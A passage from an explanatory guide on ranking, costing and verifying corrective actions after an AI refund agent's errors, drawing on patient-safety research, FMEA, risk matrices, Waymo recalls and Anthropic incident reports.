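Without the first step, the retailer could give a grave harm too little weight because it is unlikely. If it expected the agent to leak two customers' addresses a year and priced each leak at $500 in compensation, it would refuse to spend more than $1,000 a year on prevention, although a leaked address could put someone in danger. For harms like this, the retailer should first set a limit, such as a login that opens only the current customer's orders, and then look for the cheapest way to meet it. The list of such harms has to stay short, or there will be nothing left to rank. Reasonable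 tests for including a harm are whether someone could be seriously hurt, whether the damage would be permanent, and whether the firm would break the law.

For the second step, the retailer multiplies how often a failure happens by how long it lasts, how many actions are exposed to it, and what each error costs. With three bad prompt edits a year, each like the one in the example:

3 edits × 9 days × 2,000 refunds × 4% extra errors × $80 = $172,800 a year

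The everyday errors, which nobody has treated as an incident, cost 20 × $80 × 365, or $584,000 a year, more than three times as much.

The estimate of three edits a year is a guess. If the retailer has seen one bad edit in one year, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The fifth step is included because estimates like this are uncertain.

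The fourth step can change the order of work. A test gate needs past requests with known right answers, and auditors produce those as they check refunds. The retailer may therefore have to start auditing before it can build the gate, even if the gate ranks higher.

### The action hierarchy

Hospitals can compare remedies more quickly with an action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed in 2001 and modelled on one that industry had long used for workplace hazards. The VA's hierarchy sorts remedies by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The hospital examples below come from the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to investigating harm to patients.

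| Strength | In a hospital | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that physically cannot connect to the wrong device | A refund tool that rejects amounts above a cap, or software that will not publish a prompt until it passes its tests |
| Intermediate | Computer alerts about drug interactions, checklists, two nurses calculating a dose independently | A checklist for approvers, or an alert when a return is late |
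| Weaker | One person checking another's calculation, warnings, new policies, training | Approval of refunds, staff retraining |

The daily audit does not fit the hierarchy well because it finds errors after the money has gone, and the hierarchy mostly describes ways to prevent them. The closest match is probably a double check, which is weaker.

According to the guide, investigators should find at least one stronger or intermediate action in each review. The guide describes training as often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone.

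Good evidence supports the general idea, though it comes from studies of physical injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering controls, such as guards on machines, reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially when they worked without anyone deciding to use them. Safety training was ineffective on its own. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the literature search ended in July 2015.

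In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) object that the hierarchy ignores how well a remedy fits the hazard. If staff make mistakes because they do not know a procedure, training may work better than changing the equipment. They also point out that "training" covers everything from a lecture to a realistic simulation, and that these have different effects.

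The refund case supports their objection. The hierarchy puts the cap on refund size at the top, but the cap would have stopped almost none of the wrong refunds, because most were small. It puts approval of refunds over $200 at the bottom, although approval could save more than it costs. The hierarchy is better for finding remedies than for choosing among them. An investigator who has listed only weaker remedies can use it to look for a stronger one.

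### How often investigators recommend weak remedies

Investigators seldom recommend strong remedies. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 Australian investigations of the most serious harm to patients. They rated 43% of the recommendations weak and 51% medium, which leaves about 6% strong. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of earlier research, reports that less than 7% were strong. *Our first review* found that when investigators in Hong Kong's public hospitals blamed staff behaviour, they generally recommended sharing the incident at meetings, re-educating the staff involved or holding one-off training.

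A better method of investigation does not seem to lead to stronger recommendations by itself. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from an English mental health trust before and after it adopted a method for investigating the whole system. Administrative controls, the weakest class of remedy, made up 82% of the recommendations before and 89% after. The comparison covers only seven reports from each period, and the later ones dealt with different kinds of incident, so the rise may mean little.

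The percentages also depend on the scale. The scale that Challinor and colleagues used generally puts training and updated procedures in the bottom class, while the Veterans Affairs version rates checklists and simulation-based training as intermediate. More importantly, these studies rated the type of remedy and did not measure whether the harm happened again. They show that investigators favour remedies that rely on people, but they are weaker evidence that those remedies failed.

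One reason may be that investigators rarely cost their proposals. Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, rated 36 of 39 recommendations from England's national patient safety investigators weak and none strong. They then interviewed senior people at the organisations that receive such recommendations, one of whom complained, "You haven't demonstrated the business case for it." The investigators said they had softened recommendations after recipients called them unachievable. An engineer who wants the retailer to build a test gate will probably face the same objection about the business case, and a cost estimate is a good way to answer it.

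### Why multiplied scores misrank failures

Manufacturers often rank risks with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways each step of a process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice). Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

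The scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of several scores has no clear meaning. Two invented failures can illustrate this, assuming each step on the retailer's severity and occurrence scales stands for a tenfold increase.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Yearly loss |
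|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a whole weekend's refunds twice | 7 (about $300,000) | 2 (once a year) | 5 | 70 | $300,000 |
| The agent refunds an item that the customer kept | 4 (about $300) | 4 (100 times a year) | 5 | 80 | $30,000 |

The second failure gets the higher score when severity and occurrence are multiplied, but it costs a tenth as much. Few teams check what amounts their scores represent before multiplying them. On scales like these, adding the two scores would give the right order (9 against 8), because it is equivalent to multiplying the amounts they represent.

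Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe further oddities. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising the first score, severity, by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second. A small disagreement about one score can therefore reorder the list.

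In a test of the method, two hospital teams analysed the use of two antibiotics. Neither team listed missed doses, the most common problem in the hospitals' incident reports (seven of 22 relevant reports). The numbers are small, but they suggest that a team should read its incident records before brainstorming.

In 2019, US and German car industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an action priority, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. For a high priority, the team must either take action or explain in writing why the existing controls are enough.

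*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes two failures that both score 120 under the old method. One threatens life but is easy to detect (10, 6 and 2), and the other has a barely noticeable effect but is hard to detect (2, 6 and 10). The new table rates the first high and the second low. It also ranks the retailer's two failures correctly, rating the double payment medium and the kept item low.

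Barsalou then compared the methods on 10,000 simulated sets of scores. Of these, 3,199 counted as high in the table, and 5,141 reached a risk priority number of 100, a cut-off that some firms use. A firm with that cut-off would have missed 249 of the sets that counted as high, because they fell below 100. The simulated scores were spread evenly and real scores are not, so the proportions will differ in practice.

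The table is still not enough to choose a remedy, because it ranks failures and leaves out costs. A life-threatening failure can also rank low if it is rare and easy to detect, which is another reason to set grave harms apart first.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix rates hazards on a grid of likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

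Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military matrix. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first leak as medium risk, because each spill is negligible, and the second as high risk. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

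The retailer would make the same mistake with that matrix. An everyday wrong refund costs $80, so it would count as frequent and negligible, which gives a medium rating. A bad prompt edit costs $57,600, so it might count as occasional and critical, which gives a high rating. But the everyday wrong refunds cost more in total, at $584,000 a year compared with $172,800 for the bad edits.

Matrices may still be useful for showing a board the main risks on one page, but their design matters. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reported two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always easier to understand than a short text. People understood the matrix better when the axis labels rose as steeply as the risks did, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

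The dollar estimates that follow are guesses too, and they look more precise than they are. Their advantage is that anyone can see a guess such as "three bad edits a year", change it and check whether the decision changes. Krisper recommends giving each input a range and simulating many combinations, but for six remedies, changing one figure at a time is probably enough.

### Pricing the six remedies

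The estimates for the refund agent rest on these assumptions:

- Three bad edits a year reach customers, and each lasts nine days unless a remedy ends it sooner.
- On top of those, the agent pays 20 wrong refunds a day.
- Wrong refunds average $80 and vary in size as other refunds do, so 35% of their value is in refunds over $200.
- The retailer recovers none of the money.
- All labour costs $30 an hour, and each review takes three minutes.
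- Reviewers who approve refunds catch 60% of the wrong ones.

| Remedy | Yearly saving if used alone | First-year cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test gate for prompt edits | $121,000 | $23,000 | $98,000 |
| Approval of refunds over $200 | $159,000 | $88,000 | $71,000 |
| Hard cap on refund size | $40,000 | $2,400 | $37,000 |
| Daily audited sample | $134,000 | $110,000 | $25,000 |
| Staff retraining | $9,000 | $1,500 | $7,000 |
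| Approval of every refund | $454,000 | $1,095,000 | −$641,000 |

**Test gate.** The gate stops 70% of bad edits, which saves 0.7 × $172,800. This is lower than the 96% estimated earlier for a 500-request test, because it assumes that about a quarter of bad edits affect a kind of request that the test lacks. The cost assumes 50 edits a year:

- 200 hours to build the gate: $6,000
- 25 hours to prepare the test cases, and 60 hours a year to keep them current: $2,550
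- two hours of staff time and $20 of model use for each edit: $4,000
- one day's delay for each edit, at $200: $10,000.

Engineers usually cost more than $30 an hour. At $100 an hour, building the gate would cost $20,000 instead of $6,000, but the gate would still have the highest net saving.

**Approval of refunds over $200.** Employees spend eight hours a day reviewing 160 refunds. They see 35% of the money refunded in error and catch 60% of what they see, so the saving is 0.35 × 0.6 × ($584,000 + $172,800). About three-quarters of this comes from everyday errors, so the remedy mostly addresses a different problem from the one that led to the investigation. The estimate leaves out the cost of making customers wait and of refusing valid refunds.

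Having reviewers approve every refund would cost $1.1 million a year but save only $757,000, even if they caught every error. The retailer can therefore reject this remedy without knowing the actual catch rate.

The same figures show where to set the limit for approval. A review costs $1.50. It saves the value of the refund, times the chance that the refund is wrong (about 1.3% over the year), times the catch rate. The two are equal when

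refund value = $1.50 / (0.013 × 0.6) ≈ $190

so $200 is close to the best limit under these assumptions. On an average refund below $200, worth about $57, the retailer would spend $1.50 to save about 44 cents.

A daily audit of a 200-refund sample takes ten hours. It shortens the time each bad edit lasts from nine days to two. At $6,400 a day and three bad edits a year, that saves $134,400 a year. The audit does not reduce everyday errors, because it finds them after payment.

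**Hard cap.** The cap's benefit is the hardest to estimate because it guards against a failure that has not happened. Suppose that once in ten years a fault makes the agent treat cents as dollars, and it pays 50 refunds of about $8,000 instead of $80 before someone stops it. The loss would be $396,000, or about $40,000 a year on average. A cap of $1,000 would block nearly all of it. The cost of the cap comes from 20 hours of engineering and ten minutes a day of staff time to handle valid refunds above the limit.

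Nobody can check the guess of once in ten years, but the cap would pay for itself if the fault happened at least once every 160 years or so. If the retailer already has the automatic switch that disables refunds when hourly payments triple, the switch would stop this fault after about three refunds. The cap would then save about as much as it costs, and would mainly be a backup in case the switch failed.

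**Retraining.** Ten employees spend three hours each on a course that takes 20 hours to prepare. The estimated saving assumes that the course prevents 5% of bad edits, which is another guess. Retraining saves about $5.80 for each dollar spent, compared with $5.40 for the gate, so it would rank slightly higher by that ratio. But it would leave 95% of the loss from bad edits in place. Net saving is the better measure unless the retailer can afford only the cheapest remedies.

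### Savings that overlap

According to the table, the gate and the audit together save $255,000 a year, but the bad edits they deal with cost only $173,000. The savings partly overlap, because an edit that the gate stops never reaches the audit.

| Remedy | Saving alone | Saving once the gate exists | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of refunds over $200 | $159,000 | $134,000 | $88,000 |
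| Hard cap | $40,000 | $40,000 | $2,400 |
| Daily audited sample | $134,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Staff retraining | $9,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |

The separate savings from the gate, the audit and the $200 approvals add up to $414,000, but used together they save about $286,000. So after choosing the first remedy, the retailer should recalculate the savings from the others before choosing the second.

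The audit's value changes most once the gate exists. It then costs about $69,000 a year more than it saves on bad edits, but it can also detect failures that never pass through the gate, such as a supplier's unannounced update or an outdated policy document. To break even, it would have to catch about 1.5 of these a year, each as costly as a bad edit. That seems high, since a study that tracked 189 model endpoints found a little under one suspected change per endpoint a year, and not every change does harm.

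A smaller audit is easier to justify. Checking 100 refunds a day costs $55,000. With an alert at five wrong refunds, it would catch a bad edit on 56% of days instead of 87%. Each failure would therefore last about 0.6 days longer and cost about $4,100 more. The smaller audit breaks even if it also catches one failure of another kind about every two years. It also gives the retailer a current error rate and new test cases, and the other estimates depend on both. Halving the audit therefore seems better than dropping it.

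### Changing the doubtful figures

The next table shows the net saving when one figure changes. The last two columns assume that the gate already exists.

| Change | Test gate | Approvals over $200 | Audit of 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $98,000 | $46,000 | −$69,000 |
| One bad edit a year | $18,000 | $39,000 | −$96,000 |
| Six bad edits a year | $219,000 | $57,000 | −$29,000 |
| The gate stops only 30% of bad edits | $29,000 | $60,000 | −$15,000 |
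| Approvers catch only 30% of errors | $98,000 | −$21,000 | −$69,000 |
| Each review takes five minutes | $98,000 | −$12,000 | −$142,000 |

The gate saves more than it costs in every row, although it does not always rank first, so the retailer can start building it without better data. The full audit never saves enough to cover its cost if only bad edits are counted.

With the gate in place, reviewers need to catch about 39% of errors for approvals to break even. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the retailer would lose about $57,000 a year. Refund reviewers have an easier task if they can see the order records, but the retailer should plant some known errors and measure the catch rate before it commits to a year of approvals.

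### A remedy missing from the list

A ranking can only compare remedies that someone has proposed. The action hierarchy is a reason to look for remedies that do not rely on anyone's attention, and none of the six candidates is such a remedy for the most obvious error, refunding a return made after the deadline. The refund tool could automatically compare the return date with the deadline and reject late returns.

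If half of all wrong refunds are for late returns, the check would save about $378,000 a year, more than any of the six except approval of every refund. If it took 100 hours to build, it would cost $3,000. Even if late returns were only 5% of wrong refunds, it would save $38,000 a year. The retailer can find the real share by sorting the errors from its audits. If two weeks of audits found 28 wrong refunds and 14 were for late returns, the true share would probably be between about 30% and 70%.

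This check would also change the value of the other remedies. With half the errors gone and the gate in place, requiring approval above $200 would save about $67,000 and cost $88,000. The best approval threshold would rise from $190 to about $460.

### Temporary controls

The strongest remedies usually take longest to build. The National Patient Safety Foundation and the Minnesota Department of Health both accept weaker actions as temporary measures until stronger ones are ready. A temporary control makes sense if it prevents more loss than it costs and does not delay the permanent one.

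Suppose the gate takes six weeks. At three bad edits a year, the retailer can expect to lose about $20,000 to bad edits in that time. It has two obvious ways to reduce this:

- **Stop all prompt edits.** This would prevent the whole loss. But it would hold back about six edits for an average of three weeks each, at $200 a day, which costs about $25,000.
- **Test each edit by hand on 50 past requests.** This takes two and a half hours per edit, or about $450 in total. If staff hold back any edit that produces two or more errors, they would catch roughly half of the bad edits, saving about $10,000. They would also hold back about 9% of harmless edits.

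The manual test is the better choice, although it would be a poor permanent control. If the harm were grave, such as the agent leaking addresses, the retailer should instead switch off the agent's access to them until the permanent remedy is ready, whatever the delay costs.

A temporary control is not worth adding if the lasting one is only a few days away, or if the same engineers would have to build both. A temporary control should have an end date and a named person who can extend it. Otherwise, the retailer may keep paying $240 a day for approvals after the deadline check has made most of them unnecessary. The temporary control may also seem sufficient, so nobody finishes the gate.

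### Who accepts the remaining risk

With the gate, the $200 approvals and the smaller audit in place, the agent would still pay out about $470,000 a year in wrong refunds, nearly all of it through everyday errors. The deadline check could roughly halve that. Someone has to decide whether the rest is acceptable, or the retailer will accept it by default.

The National Patient Safety Foundation holds that only an organisation's top leadership can accept risk on its behalf, and that leaders should not delegate this. It wants the chief executive, or another senior leader, to approve or reject each proposed action and to write down the reason for a rejection. At the retailer, the support manager would be a poor choice to sign, because tighter controls would slow the service that the manager is responsible for. The chief executive should sign a one-page statement that gives:

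- the expected yearly loss and its plausible range
- any grave harm that remains possible, and the limit that applies to it
- the remedies the retailer rejected, and why
- the date on which the acceptance expires, or an error rate that would end it sooner.

The leader who signs should not also have to carry out every remedy. The foundation recommends giving each action a date and one person with the authority and resources to complete it. It advises against using a committee, because that dilutes responsibility. It also recommends starting a review within 72 hours of recognising the need for one, and treats a review that takes more than 45 days as a warning sign.

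| When | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Require the manual test on 50 requests for every prompt edit | Support manager |
| First 72 hours | Add the cap to the refund tool, and fix the limits for grave harms | On-call engineer |
| Weeks 1 and 2 | Start the audit of 200 refunds a day and the approvals over $200, both as temporary controls, and count the late returns | Support manager |
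| Weeks 2 to 6 | Build the deadline check, then the test gate, and end the manual test when the gate works | Engineering manager |
| Week 6 | Retrain staff who edit prompts, using the gate's test cases | Support manager |
| End of the quarter | Measure the approvers' catch rate, reset or end the approvals, halve the audit, and sign for the remaining risk | Chief executive, on figures from the finance team |

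The deadline check comes before the gate because it is quicker to build and probably saves more. The schedule leaves out approval of every refund, but the retailer should keep the calculation behind that decision, since someone is likely to propose such approval again after the next incident.

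## Checking that the new controls work and last

The retailer's schedule gives every control an owner and a date. Meeting those dates would show only that the controls exist. The retailer also needs evidence that they work, and separate evidence that the agent now pays fewer wrong refunds.

| Question | Evidence | In the refund case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the control installed? | A record that someone other than its builder has checked | The release software refuses to publish a prompt that failed its tests | Whether the tests can recognise a bad prompt |
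| Does it work when tested? | Replays of the original failure and variants of it, and drills | The gate rejects the bad edit and others like it | Whether real failures resemble the tests |
| Has the failure become rarer? | Failures counted over a stated exposure, before and after | Wrong refunds per 1,000 audited | Whether the control caused the change |

The answers can differ, as they did at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Some of its cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars then handled such stops better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Every affected car had the update by the time Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with the US road safety regulator, the National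 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The incidents continued. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining two from January 2026 in Austin, Texas. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate and said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

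Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to see the car and report it.

### Replaying the failure and running drills

The retailer can begin by submitting the original bad edit to the new test gate. The edit should produce about 25 wrong refunds in 500 past requests, and the gate should reject it. The gate should also pass the prompt that was in use before the edit, because a gate that rejected everything would stop the bad edit too.

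A gate built after one failure will probably catch a repeat of that failure, but variants are a harder test. Employees who have not seen the gate's test cases could write 30 harmful edits, such as one that asks the agent to be generous to loyal customers or one that shortens the returns policy. If the gate stops 21 of them, its catch rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 83%.

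The deadline check is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a request adds little. Testers should instead try awkward cases, such as a return scanned just after midnight, an order that arrived in two parcels or a deadline extended for Christmas.

Alerts depend on people responding, so the retailer has to practise the response. On a Saturday, a tester could enter a false count of eight wrong refunds in the audit. The support manager should then order a second sample within four hours. If that doesn't happen, the alert should pass to the on-call engineer. The tester records when the alert went out, when someone read it and when they acted. A rollback drill measures how many minutes the engineer needs to restore the old version.

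Drills are better at finding broken controls than at proving that controls are reliable. One failed drill may be enough to reveal that an alert goes to someone who has left the firm, but even if four quarterly drills all succeed, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 53%.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose testers check n independent refunds and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still gives a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

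(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean refunds, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.5% would take about 600. But 300 clean refunds would almost rule out a return of the bad edit, because the chance of that happening at a 5% error rate is about one in five million.

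A few failures need not end the test, but they make it longer.

| Failures found | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 780 | 7,800 |

The trials have to be independent. Three hundred refunds for the same faulty kettle may amount to little more than one trial. The testers should also fix the number of trials in advance. If the true failure rate is 1%, there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials, but a team that restarts after each failure has a 40% chance of getting a clean run within ten attempts.

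### Counting recurrences

A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the number of times the failure could have happened. For bad prompt edits, the exposure is the number of edits. If nobody edited the prompt during a quarter, the lack of failures that quarter is no evidence that the gate works.

Even with normal editing, rare failures take a long time to count. If bad edits happen three times a year, the chance of seeing none in six months is e^(−1.5), or 22%, even without a new control. The rule of three also applies to time, so showing that the rate is below one a year would take three years without a bad edit. The retailer will probably have replaced the model by then, so for failures this rare it has to rely mostly on replays and on the log of edits that the gate rejected.

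Everyday wrong refunds are common enough to count. Suppose the deadline check is meant to cut their share from 1% to 0.5%. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting that drop requires about 4,700 audited refunds before the check and 4,700 after it. At 200 audits a day, each period takes a little over three weeks, so the retailer should measure the effect before it halves the audit.

The count may fall for reasons other than the new control. Firms tend to add controls after an unusually bad period, and the next period is often better whatever they do. The deadline check avoids much of this problem because its log lists each late return that it rejected. If a control has no such log, the retailer could introduce it for half of its customers and compare the two groups over the same days.

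### Anthropic's promises and its next failures

After the faults of August and September 2025, Anthropic promised to improve detection in three ways. Outsiders can partly check these improvements using its account of the Claude Code problems in April 2026.

| Promise in September 2025 | Report in April 2026 | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that better separate working versions from broken ones | Evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems | They were still too narrow for changes to the product |
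| Continuous evaluations on production systems | The company could immediately confirm that its API and the systems running the models were unaffected | The new checks may have helped here |
| Better tools for investigating user reports | One bug took more than a week to find and confirm | Nobody outside can tell whether it would otherwise have taken longer |

The 2025 faults were in the systems that serve the models, while the 2026 faults were in the product built around them: a default setting, the handling of old reasoning and a line in the prompt. An evaluation that sent requests straight to the model would have missed the 2026 faults. They therefore do not show that Anthropic broke its promises or that the promised measures failed. If those measures caught later faults in the serving systems before users noticed, the public would probably never hear of it.

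The comparison does show that Anthropic still depended on users to detect a fall in quality. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems. In 2025, it also said it needed a continuous signal from users. The faults lasted about as long in both years: 30, 8 and up to 18 days in 2025, and 34, 15 and 4 days in 2026. Six faults are too few to reveal a trend, but they give no sign that detection became much faster.

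### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway case is a clearer test of recurrence, because similar failures happened again after the company installed remedies. The events up to June in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. The later events come mainly from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

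| Date in 2026 | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway driving and decided on a recall on 8 June |
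| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo updated all driverless cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo released another update on 6 November |
| 9 and 10 November | Three cars entered a construction closure, and the next day another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere |
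| 19 November | | Waymo filed two more recalls |

The April and May failures involved variants of the same hazard. Waymo first worked on how cars responded to planned closures, and a month later cars entered construction lanes by driving between cones. According to the filing, the cars had failed to recognise the zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. The June software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo also enabled its remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

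The filing gives installation dates but no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how well the remedy worked before the cars returned. In late July, Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) still described the return as just beginning. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the pattern had persisted despite the steps Waymo took after May. It will keep the ban until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

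The problem recurred, so the June remedy was incomplete, but it might still have reduced how often the problem happened. Waymo has not published the number of closures its cars passed correctly. The recalled fleet also grew from 3,871 vehicles to 4,488, and the November recall included a newer generation of the driving system that the June recall did not cover.

Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days. If the update of 6 November had changed nothing, the chance of at least one more incident by 9 November would be about 48%. If it had cut the rate by 90%, the chance would be about 6%. The three cars entered the same closure, so it seems right to count them as one event. That event makes a large improvement unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

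One of the November recalls concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision and that Waymo had already finished the update on 6 November. The other recall covers closed freeway lanes and still had no fix on 30 November. Keeping the cars off freeways contains that problem only while the restriction is in place.

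### Fewer injuries overall, and a fault that returned

Waymo's general safety record is good. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The two figures cover different mileage and possibly different kinds of crash, but both are large reductions.

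This record is almost no evidence of whether the closed-lane remedy works, because an average over all driving can stay excellent while one rare fault continues. Waymo published the 82% figure in September, before the autumn incidents, and those incidents would not have changed it because they caused no collisions or injuries.

The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the fault is harmless. With 11 incidents and no collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is about 24% per incident, and higher if we count the three cars on 9 November as one event. Construction workers on foot could be badly hurt in such a collision.

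A pause can also cause harm, since some passengers will switch to human drivers. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo analysed, its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. That figure combines all kinds of road, so the gain on freeways could be quite different. Still, the lower crash rate is a reason to apply the restriction only to the roads where the fault occurs, as California and Waymo have done.

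### Completion and decay

It is hard to find figures on how many corrective actions AI firms complete, partly because reporters often cover a plan and never follow up. Recall filings are more informative. Waymo's five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 show that a corrective action can be completed and still fail.

| Recall | Vehicles | Was the remedy installed? | Did the failure return? |
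|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Yes, in all | Yes |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Only temporary limits at first | Unclear |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Yes, in all | Yes, or a close variant did |
| Traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | 4,488 | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No, as of 30 November | Freeway rides are paused |

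In the flooding case, the regulator, NHTSA, asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy (letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Five recalls at one company are not enough to estimate a general completion rate. Waymo also owns its cars and can update them remotely, so installing a fix is easier for Waymo than for a firm that has to change how people work.

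Controls that depend on people tend to weaken over time. Amazon reportedly had a two-person approval rule that some teams didn't have in place and others bypassed, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Technical controls can also stop working when someone changes a setting or gives the agent a new way around a limit.

Suppose each control has a 3% chance of lapsing unnoticed in any month. After a year without tests, a given control would have a 69% chance of still working. The chance that five independent controls would all still be working is only 16%. If the retailer tested and repaired a control once a year, it would work about 84% of the time on average, compared with about 96% if the retailer did so every quarter.

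These tests can be quick. Each quarter, an employee can submit the old bad edit to the gate, use a test account to request a refund one day past the deadline, and plant a few errors in the approval queue. The retailer should also repeat the tests after any change of model, supplier or payment software.

### When to loosen or remove a control

Firms rarely remove a control unless someone has the job of asking whether they still need it. An expiry date gives that job to the control's owner, who by that date has to show what the control has caught and what burden it has imposed, or let it end.

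For example, suppose reviewers examine 1,000 refunds over $200 after the deadline check is in place and correctly stop none. By the rule of three, they are probably stopping fewer than 0.3%. At an average of $350 per refund, each review saves at most about $1.05 and costs $1.50, so the retailer could raise the $200 limit or end the approvals. It should first plant some errors to confirm that the reviewers are still checking.

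This reasoning does not suit controls against rare and severe harm. The retailer should keep a login that gives access to only one customer's orders, even if it blocks nothing for years, because it costs little and a single failure could expose every customer.

A stronger control can also replace a weaker one, but the operator should test the new one before removing the old one. Anthropic's compiler fault of August 2025 surfaced when engineers removed an old workaround too early. Anthropic eventually adopted a better remedy, replacing the fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one after discovering that the exact method was no longer too slow.

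The retailer can run the two controls together for a few weeks and count what the old one still catches. It can then loosen the old control for a tenth of refunds and check the audit results before loosening it further. Whoever approves the change should be accountable for wrong refunds as well as for speed.

### Outside checks in December 2026

An operator that judges its own remedies has an incentive to conclude that they work. Outsiders can help, but the main arrangements for involving them in AI oversight differ in legal force and in how much they show about whether a remedy works.

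| Arrangement | Who it covers | Main deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases | Applies from 2 August 2026, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
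| Commitments to the White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

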